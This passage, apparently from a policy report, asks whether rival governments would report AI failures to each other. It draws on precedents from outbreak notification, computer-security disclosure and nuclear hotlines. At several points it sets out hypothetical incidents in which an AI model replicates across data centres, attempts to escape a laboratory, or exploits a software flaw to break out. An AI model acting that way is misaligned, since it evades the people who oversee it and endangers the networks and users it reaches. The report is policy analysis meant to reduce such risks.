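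Mexico was more open. It reported an unexplained respiratory outbreak in Veracruz on 12 April 2009, before anyone had found the new virus in a Mexican patient. American laboratories identified the virus in two Californian children that week, and a Canadian laboratory soon found it in samples from Mexico. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that no single finding in Mexico or the United States was exceptional, and that the pandemic could have taken longer to detect if the two countries had not shared their findings. By being open, Mexico learned the cause sooner than it could have alone. But other countries responded with flight bans and restrictions on pork, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork, and Chinese officials quarantined Mexican travellers who had no symptoms.

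In the first weeks of COVID-19, the regulations worked about as well as anyone could have hoped, but they were not enough, because a government can meet the deadline for its first message and still hold back what other countries most need. WHO noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health commission on 31 December 2019, asked China about it the next day and had an answer on 3 January. But the answer left out a great deal. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues, and Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for days before a Shanghai team published it on 11 January. Officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

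Part of *P*, the penalty for hiding the truth, fell on a country that asked questions. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins in April 2020, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. Beijing said it was responding to unfair pricing, but few in Canberra believed that. Other governments could see that accusing China might hurt their trade.

South Africa's experience with Omicron is the standard example of a country punished for speaking up. Its scientists found an unusual cluster of mutations, and the government told WHO on 24 November 2021 and the public a day later. Britain suspended flights that evening, and the United States announced restrictions on eight southern African countries the day after. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for being good at sequencing viruses. Dutch scientists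 later found the variant in samples taken before the announcement, so it was already in the Netherlands when the Dutch government banned flights.

However, South Africa had already suffered travel bans after reporting an earlier variant in December 2020, and it still reported Omicron promptly. Academic laboratories did much of the sequencing, and scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found Omicron, so the government could hardly have kept it secret. South Africa's openness may therefore reflect how little choice its government had more than how governments weigh punishment.

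The same thing happened this year. On 15 May 2026 Congo and Uganda announced cases of a rare strain of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Two days later WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) thanked both for their "frankness" and advised that "no country should close its borders". The next day the United States barred foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to CDC's *Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), although the order cited confirmed cases only in Congo and Uganda. Uganda had recorded 19 cases by June, nearly all in Congolese nationals. According to AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026), Uganda's top health official argued that blanket bans "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly".

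Uganda has also imposed travel restrictions, so governments seem to judge such bans mostly by who is imposing them. In June Uganda suspended flights and bus and boat crossings to Congo to protect itself, and in October it stopped people who had been in Congo from changing planes at its airports, according to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026).

### Ignorance or reluctance

A government may report an outbreak late because it did not know about it or because it did not want to admit it. Chan and colleagues (2010) tried to measure delays in discovery and disclosure separately for 281 outbreaks that WHO verified between 1996 and 2009, estimating when each one began, was discovered and was announced. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public announcement. Over the period, these times fell by about 7% and 6% a year, respectively.

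*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added another 66 outbreaks. Over the longer period, discovery became about 5.5% faster each year, but announcement only 2.5% faster. Most of the typical delay came before discovery, so ignorance was a bigger problem than reluctance. The least democratic countries were an exception. Their outbreaks took a median of 10 days to discover and 32.5 to become public, against 17 and 23 in the most democratic. The three-week gap between discovery and announcement looks like reluctance, but Kluberg and colleagues found no consistent trend across levels of democracy.

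These studies cannot show how honest governments were, because an announcement could come from a newspaper or a doctor. If journalists exposed an outbreak that officials were hiding, the data would record it as public. The studies also cannot count outbreaks that stayed hidden, because they start from WHO's public bulletins. Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) caution in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* that WHO publishes these bulletins selectively. The data could easily omit a successful deception, such as the Soviet Union's false account of the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

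*Concealing Disease*, a 2019 study by the political scientist Worsnop, used data on the timeliness of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 and found that both unwillingness and inability to report contributed to delays. It therefore recommends that governments make reporting less damaging economically and politically, as well as pay for better surveillance. Its evidence is indirect, since the data don't show what ministers were thinking. But it fits the argument in *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) that states conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise to hold back once they know.

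### What made governments report

Meningitis in Africa offers the best test of how rewards and punishments affect reporting. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination. The vaccine cost about $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, and Saudi officials were said to focus on travellers from countries where the disease was common. Reporting an outbreak could therefore cause trouble for a country's pilgrims. From 1996 reporting brought help, because an international group offered subsidised vaccines to countries whose reports showed an epidemic.

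*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compares what 54 African countries reported before and after each change. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by 6.2 points a year once vaccines were on offer. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change significantly. With measles as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 3.4 points and became statistically weak, while the estimated rise grew to 6.6 points. The evidence that help encouraged reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that punishment discouraged it.

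Most of the change came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", where epidemics were less common. These countries could plausibly report no cases, but nobody would have believed the same report from a country in the middle of the belt. Incentives mattered most where concealment was easiest, as the inequality in the earlier section predicts.

The study has two main weaknesses. It counts countries that reported at least one case, so it cannot distinguish a hidden outbreak from a year without one. WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis around the time the vaccines arrived, which could explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better methods should have helped most inside the belt, where they found the smaller effect, but they accept that their data cannot prove causation.

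Outside surveillance also weakens the case for silence, because a government whose rival will probably find out may face the same punishment anyway. If the punishment is the same either way, then with the illustrative values used earlier, reporting the replicating model adds only 2 to the expected punishment, while reporting the near miss in a closed laboratory adds 9.

Ge tested a version of this argument on WHO's power to publish without consent. In Ge's model, countries with close ties to the major Western powers report anyway, because they can expect aid and few bans. Isolated countries can expect mainly bans, so they report only if WHO would expose them in any case. Ge counted 2,874 WHO bulletins on 151 countries and measured isolation by how far each country's votes at the United Nations differed from America's. After the reform, bulletins increased more for countries further from the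 United States. Each additional unit of distance was associated with an extra increase of 8% to 38%, depending on the statistical controls. Isolation from China or Russia had no such effect.

The wide range makes the size of the effect uncertain, and more bulletins do not necessarily mean faster ones. The timing also makes the cause uncertain. Ge dates the reform from 2005, when governments agreed on it, because SARS had already shown that WHO might speak without permission. Kluberg and colleagues found that discovery improved most sharply around 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. SARS itself and the spread of the internet may have contributed as much as the new legal power.

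There is much less evidence that the third remedy, limits on retaliation, works. In 2014, seven years after Article 43 took effect, about a quarter of governments restricted travel from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone during the Ebola epidemic, according to *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre*. The regulations may have prevented an unknown number of bans, but they did not stop those on southern Africa in 2021 or on Uganda this year. Staying silent does not always protect a country either. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, examine "preemptive sanctions", which countries impose because they fear an unconfirmed outbreak. South Sudan's inclusion in the American order looks like such a sanction.

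### The AI counterpart of a travel ban

A government that receives a warning about an AI failure could respond in several ways, some of which protect it much better than others:

| Response | Closest counterpart in an outbreak | Protection against this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Block the addresses of infected servers | Isolating patients | High |
| Block the model involved until its developer fixes the fault | Stopping travel from one affected area | Moderate if people reach the model through its developer, low if they can download it |
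| Ban every model from the source state | Barring all travellers from a country | Usually low |
| Impose sanctions on the developer or restrict chip exports | Banning Peruvian food | Little or none |

The first two are reasonable precautions that a source state should expect. The others are mainly punishment, though officials would probably present them as precautions too. Both governments have shown some willingness to act this way. For example, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

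These measures would hurt the two countries unequally. The leading American developers do not officially sell their models in China, so a Chinese ban would cost them little revenue. Chinese developers want customers around the world, and an American ban that allies copied could close some of their best markets. Washington also controls exports of advanced chips that Chinese laboratories need. China can retaliate, for example by limiting exports of rare-earth minerals, but *S* is probably larger for Beijing when the failure involves a commercial model. The United States, as the leader in AI, has more secrets to lose by reporting an accident.

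Ge's model gives another reason for pessimism. In the model, countries hesitate to ban travel from close partners because a ban also hurts the country that imposes it. The American and Chinese AI industries have been separating for years, so each government could ban the other's models with little harm to its own users. A warning about an AI failure might therefore meet a harsher response than the overall trade between the two countries would suggest.

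A private warning is somewhat less dangerous to the country that gives it than a public one. South Africa's announcement reached every government, and many imposed bans. A bilateral warning would reach only one, although a rival has more reason than most to exploit it. The two governments could also copy Article 43 by promising to restrict only the systems named in a warning, to explain any restriction within 48 hours and to lift it after a fixed period. But a time limit is a weak safeguard. The American orders against travellers from Uganda all had fixed terms, and officials kept renewing them. Some countries still had restrictions in place in October, after Uganda's own outbreak had ended, according to allAfrica's *Ssenyonyi Seeks Answers Over Travel Restrictions On Ugandans After Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

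Help is easier to promise credibly, because the reporting state soon sees whether it arrives. If Beijing reported a model spreading through American data centres, Washington could disconnect the servers within hours and send back what its engineers had learned. A laboratory that has already stopped an escape attempt needs no such help, so its government would risk punishment by reporting the attempt and gain little in return. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that countries with little reason to report outbreaks also have little reason to look for them, and a government that expected sanctions might likewise avoid asking its AI companies about failures.

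## Does the warning hand over a weapon? Computer security teams and software flaws

News of a cholera outbreak may lead a rival to ban imports, but nobody can use it to spread cholera. Warnings about software are riskier to send because American and Chinese offices run many of the same programs. An engineer who explains how an intruder got into one computer may also be explaining how to get into millions of others. This danger is part of *V*, the value of what a message gives away. Computer security teams have dealt with it for almost 40 years.

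### How the teams work

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He had meant it to spread unnoticed, but it kept reinfecting the same machines and overloaded several thousand of them, perhaps a tenth of the network. A friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the message arrived too late to help because the worm had congested the route. Governments would likewise need a way to report AI incidents that the incident cannot block.

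Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team. Other teams followed, but they worked together badly when a second worm spread, so in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has more than 700 members in over 100 countries. China's national team, CNCERT, joined in 2002.

A typical case runs like this:

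1. A company, a researcher or a foreign team reports something suspicious.
2. Engineers confirm it and extract "indicators", such as the addresses the intruder's traffic comes from and the fingerprints of malicious files.
3. They look up who owns each address. If the machine is abroad, they send the indicators to the national team there.
4. That team asks the hosting company to clean or disconnect the machine. Engineers call this a takedown request.

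Each message carries a colour code that shows how widely the recipient may share it. A red message is only for the people named in it, while a clear one may be shared with anyone.

Teams from hostile countries can cooperate in this way because they can request a takedown without accusing anyone. The owner of the machine is usually another victim, and the sender generally leaves out who it thinks is responsible, how it noticed the problem, and any flaw that has no patch yet. In June 2013, the head of CNCERT said his team had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of the year and had dealt promptly with most of them. That was only about two a week, but American companies were publicly accusing the Chinese army of hacking at the time.

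Politics affects who can belong to the network. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

### What rivals have agreed to exchange

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin approved three links between their governments, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*:

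- The two national response teams would regularly exchange indicators of malicious activity "appearing to originate from each other's territory".
- Officials could make formal inquiries about serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had linked in 1987 and staffed around the clock.
- The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council would have a direct telephone line for managing a crisis.

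In the best-known use of these links, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres to accuse Russia of hacking on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Washington had already suspended the commission that oversaw the measures, in response to Russia's seizure of Crimea. In April 2022 a Russian official said the Americans had closed the cyber channel.

The United States and China reached a similar understanding in September 2015. China had quit an earlier working group in 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Each government now promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory. They also agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and to set up a hotline for requests that stalled. Ministers met several times, but the meetings stopped after October 2017.

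Since May 2024 the United Nations has also run a directory in which governments can list a diplomatic and a technical contact for computer security incidents. More than 100 have done so. The directory could help when an AI system spreads to servers in many countries, because neither Washington nor Beijing has close ties with every country's national computer security team. But a government that receives a message through the directory does not have to act on it.

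All these arrangements were built mainly for a government that has noticed an attack and wants to contact the country it seems to come from. Under the AI channel, the government that had the accident would instead notify one that may not have noticed anything. The cyber record shows that rivals will exchange indicators, but it is therefore weak evidence that they will report their own failures.

### EternalBlue

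The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying for the United States, had a tool called EternalBlue that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to run programs on someone else's computer without a password. Some NSA employees wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine, but the agency kept it secret for over five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which many people believe was a front for the Russian government, stole the tool.

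| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | The Shadow Brokers offer stolen NSA tools for sale |
| 14 March | Microsoft issues a patch after a private warning from the NSA |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry, which encrypts files and demands a ransom, begins to spread |
| 27 June | NotPetya, which destroys data, spreads from Ukraine |

The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. By then, the chance of discovery, *d* in the inequality, had risen to nearly 1, and the flaw had lost most of its value as a secret because the likeliest rival already had it.

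Microsoft's patch protected every supported Windows computer whose owner installed it, in any country, so the agency did not need to tell Moscow or Beijing anything. A manufacturer can therefore act as an intermediary between rivals by receiving the dangerous information and sending out a fix.

The patch was released with little sign of urgency, however. When WannaCry struck 59 days later, many owners had not installed it. WannaCry reached at least 150 countries and crippled British hospitals, according to The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to 'Wanna Cry'*. It also hit Russia's Interior Ministry and Chinese universities and petrol stations. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* quotes a complaint that no senior official had told the world "This one is very serious". After 14 March, a private message urging other governments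 to install the patch within a week would have revealed almost nothing more about the flaw. But it would have hinted that the NSA had lost a weapon, so fear of embarrassment may have mattered more than *V* by then.

Publishing the finished tool did much of the damage, because even a novice can use a working exploit. Turning a bare description of a flaw into one takes time and skill, according to the Daily Herald story.

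NotPetya is closer to the cases in which rivals would need to warn each other. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which had hidden the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread using EternalBlue and stolen passwords, and disabled computers at companies far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug company Merck. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The wider spread may have been unintended. Russia had communication links to Washington meant for such an emergency, but there is no public sign that it sent a warning, which would have amounted to admitting the attack.

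### How Washington decides whether to keep a flaw

American agencies decide whether to disclose newly found flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It dates from 2010, but the White House did not publish its full rules until November 2017, after WannaCry. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, and the other agencies have five working days to say whether they have a stake in it. A board from about ten departments then considers how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. If the board votes for disclosure, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

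In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten it had previously withheld. It did not say how many it still held. After WannaCry, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the process could not be serving national security well if it left something as dangerous as EternalBlue unpatched for years. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, he also noted that outsiders could not tell whether every flaw went through the process.

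### China's 48-hour rule

China gives companies less discretion. Since September 2021, it has required companies doing business there to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. The duty still applies, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The rule also forbids people in China to give information about an unpublished flaw to any foreign party except the product's manufacturer (Schneier, *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, 2021). A Chinese AI company whose agent had used an unknown flaw to break into an American network could therefore tell the manufacturer but not the American response team.

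The rule has a defensive purpose, since security companies that see reports early can detect attacks before a patch exists. But the reports can also reach people whose job is to attack. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must share reports with the police and with CNCERT, which opens its own database to selected partners. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is a contractor that investigators have linked to the hacking of an American health insurer.

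The evidence that Chinese intelligence officers can see flaws reported under the 2021 rule is strong, but the evidence that they have used them is circumstantial. In 2017, before the rule, the security company Recorded Future found that a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security published the most serious flaws unusually late, probably because the ministry's hackers were using them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rule a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. CNCERT's database for industrial equipment published only ten flaws in 2022, down from a few hundred a year before the rule, which suggests that defenders may not be getting the full benefit of the reports.

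The Log4j case showed Chinese companies what could happen if they didn't tell the ministry about a flaw. Log4j is a free component that keeps records inside a huge number of programs. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a short line of text. Most security engineers would say that reporting it privately to the foundation was right. The ministry said it heard about the flaw from others on 9 December, and it suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months. Cary and Del Rosso infer that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code.

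The rule matters because patches take time. In 2018 and 2019, companies needed an average of nine days to patch a reported flaw, according to figures that Cary and Del Rosso cite. A ministry that receives the report on the second day would have about a week before the flaw was patched.

The American and Chinese systems work differently, but both let the government hold flaws it could use against its rival. Directly disclosing an unpatched flaw therefore fails the role-swap test. Neither government would willingly give one to the other, and neither could trust the other to use it only for defence.

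### Flaws that AI models find

Until recently, finding a serious software flaw often took a skilled person weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model changed that in spring 2026. Anthropic limited the release, so it had to decide who would get the model and who would get the list of flaws the model had found.

About 50 organisations received the model first, through Project Glasswing. The partners that Quartz (2026) names are all American, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic has not published a full list, but no Chinese body is publicly known to be on it.

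A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to an AI model at a closed meeting in Singapore in April, and the company refused, according to Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a report in *The New York Times*. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

Anthropic's general reason for excluding Chinese-controlled companies predates Mythos. In September 2025 it argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It said it withheld Mythos from the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to the newer Mythos 5 and its sister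 model, Fable 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the brief curbs had been meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

Anthropic reports each flaw it finds to whoever maintains the software, and nothing in its published policy excludes maintainers by nationality. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, according to Anthropic (2026). The projects it has named include the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, which Chinese companies use as heavily as American companies do. It keeps a project's name secret until the disclosure period ends, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese team maintains any of the unnamed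 projects. Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings confidential. After a congressman objected, Anthropic said in May that they could also inform government agencies, other companies and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

Chinese users therefore get the fix only when everyone else does. They may wait a long time, since only 629 of the 5,087 flaws had a known patch by November. The rest would give anyone who obtained the list many ways to attack. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials worry Mythos itself could become an offensive weapon. They have some reason to worry, since American agencies have been using it on their own networks and would learn which programs are weak.

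AI may reduce the benefit of hiding a single flaw, because a rival's model could soon find it too. More than 100 security experts told the Trump administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos model was "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic expected many competitors to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. But the models that find flaws keep improving, and the latest, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Knowing how such a model works may be far more useful to a rival than knowing about any flaw it has found.

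### Telling a rival how to defend itself

A detail is defensive if it helps the receiving state stop the reported failure and has little other use. It is offensive if it would still help someone break into computers after the failure was over. Most warnings could contain both kinds of detail, so the source state has to separate the two.

| Detail | Use in defence | Use in attack | When to send it to a rival |
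|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of infected servers | Block or disconnect them | Very little | At once |
| Signature of a malicious file or escaped model | Find other copies | Little, though it shows what the sender can detect | At once |
| Advice to switch off a service | Closes the hole for now | Hints at where the flaw is | At once if attacks have begun |
| The flaw itself | Lets engineers write their own protection | High until people install a patch | With the patch |
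| Working exploit code | Tests whether a defence holds | Immediate | Rarely, if ever |

Microsoft came to nearly the same division through experience. It gives security companies around the world early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers, and at least a dozen Chinese companies used to get them 24 hours or more before the public. Microsoft accused one of them of leaking in 2012 and suspected at least two more in 2021. It changed the terms in July 2025, after hackers it linked to the Chinese state had broken into more than 400 organisations through its SharePoint software. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government now receive a general written description when the patch comes out, and no exploit code, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft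 has not said that a leak caused the SharePoint attacks. Honest Chinese defenders also lose their head start under the new terms.

This sorting matters a lot in the earlier example of the replicating model. Suppose the message contained server addresses, a file signature and a description of an unpatched flaw that the model was using to spread, and that adding the description raised *V* from 15 to 60. The source state would then gain by warning only if the rival could avert more than 49% of the loss, compared with 4% without the description.

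That calculation assumes the flaw is secret, and it may not stay secret for long. A model that is already breaking into Chinese servers leaves traces that Chinese engineers can use to work out its method, so *V* falls while their need for the details grows. Anthropic's disclosure policy follows the same reasoning and sets a target of seven days instead of 30 for flaws that attackers are already using. The source state could reasonably share more about an attack under way in the rival's country than about one that engineers stopped at home.

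A government can also withhold the details of a flaw and prove later that it knew them. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the description, but anyone who later sees the description can check that it matches. Beijing or Washington could send a hash of its full technical account with the first warning and release the account once a patch was available. The hash would make it harder for the sending state to change its account afterwards, though it would not help the receiving state defend itself.

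The simplest way to handle a flaw is still to leave it out of the message and tell the manufacturer. If an American agent escaped through a flaw in Windows, Washington could send the addresses to Beijing and report the flaw to Microsoft. This works less well when the software is Chinese, because the manufacturer would have to pass the report to its government within 48 hours. Washington would then have to choose between revealing the flaw to Beijing and leaving the software's users exposed, including any in America. Telling a manufacturer would not help with a biological finding, because no company can issue a patch against a pathogen.

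## Would the warning be believed and answered? Military hotlines and malfunctions

Even a warning that omits every dangerous detail may not be received or believed. Armed forces have worked on this problem since the 1960s, because a weapon that goes off by accident looks much like an attack. After such an accident, the source state has an unusually strong reason to warn its rival quickly, since *M*, the expected harm from the rival mistaking the accident for an attack, can outweigh everything else in the inequality. But a warning reduces *M* only if the people deciding how to respond receive it in time and believe it.

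### The 1971 agreement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It has no expiry date, and it sets out when each government must or may inform the other:

- Each must give immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
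- Each must give immediate notice if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create the same risk.
- Each must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either may offer or request information.

Urgent messages would go mainly over the hotline, a teletype link that the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It had already been used this way in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American planes heading for the ship were only going to investigate.

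The duty to report accidents easily passes the role-swap test. Both countries had thousands of warheads, either might lose control of one, and a message that a missile had left its silo by mistake would reveal little that the other side's radar would not. The duty came close to being tested in October 1986, when there was an explosion on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles roughly 1,000 km from Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan about it within about a day and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Five months earlier, Gorbachev's government had warned no Western country about Chernobyl. But the American navy would almost certainly have noticed a burning submarine, and the two leaders were due to meet in Reykjavik a week later.

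Governments were less open about failures contained within their own facilities. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes. Washington apparently did not tell Moscow, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter after the news got out.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

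In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed joint centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and also discuss nuclear doctrine. Soviet negotiators wanted a narrower purpose, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) describes the danger as war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". It created one centre in the US State Department and another in the Soviet Defence Ministry. The centres took over the launch announcements required by the 1971 agreement, and either government could also use them to send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. The hotline remained available for emergencies.

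The centres work because most of their messages are routine. Negotiators agree on a format for each type of notice in advance, so staff can send one without asking a minister. The American centre translates incoming messages immediately and passes them to the agencies concerned. Staff test the line every two hours.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov publish the American centre's message counts for 2017 to 2022. The centre exchanged almost 12,900 notices under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, but only 26 about cybersecurity and 76 in the category for service and miscellaneous messages. New START traffic stayed near its usual level in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and launch notices continued after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. This is good evidence that rivals can keep up routine exchanges, but the centres have seldom had to carry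 bad news.

The best-known exception came on 11 September 2001, when the United States had put its forces on high alert and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the State Department's centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message revealed almost nothing, since the Russians could probably have detected the alert themselves. The episode also shows the value of having a second line in another building.

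### A rocket and a missile

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the Defence Ministry's radar crews. Russia's early warning system detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Yeltsin and the top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Other specialists doubt that Russia came so close to a strike.

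Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible because the centre is part of the Defence Ministry, though a message can also get lost inside a ministry. The episode counts against proposals to put the Chinese end of the AI channel in the Foreign Ministry. A warning about a stray American drone would then have to pass from one ministry to another within minutes, which the Norwegian notice failed to do in weeks.

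India's 2022 accident is stronger evidence against expecting a state to speak quickly after its weapon misfires. On the evening of 9 March, an unarmed Indian cruise missile took off by mistake, flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging some property but killing nobody. It spent less than four minutes over Pakistan, so no phone call could have helped while it was in the air. But India did not use the hotline between the two armies' directors of operations even afterwards. Pakistan announced the intrusion on 10 March. On 11 March India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, and it later dismissed three air force officers.

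Pakistan was therefore left guessing for about two days. It did not retaliate, perhaps because a single missile without a warhead, in peacetime, made little sense as an attack. India's leaders may have delayed because they needed time to learn the facts, or because they hoped to avoid an embarrassing admission about a missile they were starting to export. Their agreements with Pakistan did not clearly oblige them to report the accident. One covers accidents with nuclear weapons and another covers tests of ballistic missiles, but this was a cruise missile that India treats as conventional. A military AI accident could fall into a similar gap, since the United States and China have not said whether it comes under the 2026 incident channel or the crisis memorandum that their armed forces have yet to conclude.

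### Calls to Beijing

The leaders of the United States and China have had a secure telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries agreed on a separate Defense Telephone Link in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. The record of both is poor, though not uniformly so:

| Episode | Who had something to explain | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | United States | China left the hotline unanswered; the presidents spoke after a week |
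| Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan, 2001 | Each blamed the other | American calls went unanswered |
| Chinese fear of a surprise American attack, 2020 | United States | An American general reportedly used the defence link to reassure a Chinese counterpart |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Each blamed the other | The defence link lay dormant |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China | China declined a call from the American defence secretary |

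Elmgren and Koh cite the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 as evidence that politics can disable a hotline. They also note that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. If India and Pakistan had relied on a link with the same rule in 2022, a call requested when the missile was launched would have begun at about the time India published its explanation.

The Belgrade case matters most for AI because it began with a misidentified target. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had located the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton apologised publicly, and a month later an American envoy flew to Beijing with a detailed account of the errors. The Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing. Chinese leaders found it hard to accept that the world's best-equipped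 air force could make such a simple mistake. A working telephone would have delivered the denial that the strike was deliberate sooner, but it probably would not have persuaded them.

In 2023 the roles were partly reversed. China publicly expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian research airship blown off course, but only after the Pentagon had revealed the flight. Most American officials did not believe the explanation. Each government has now rejected an innocent explanation from the other, so American complaints about unanswered calls describe only part of the problem.

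### Seat belts for speeding drivers

Chinese officials dislike these lines because they believe the lines let American forces continue dangerous encounters at less risk. Most of these encounters happen near China's coast, because American ships and planes operate there while Chinese forces seldom approach California. Chinese officials have compared the lines to a seat belt for a speeding driver. A Chinese paper on nuclear policy from August 2023, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, insists on "the precedence of crisis prevention over crisis control" and calls it hypocritical to provoke crises while asking others to reduce nuclear risks.

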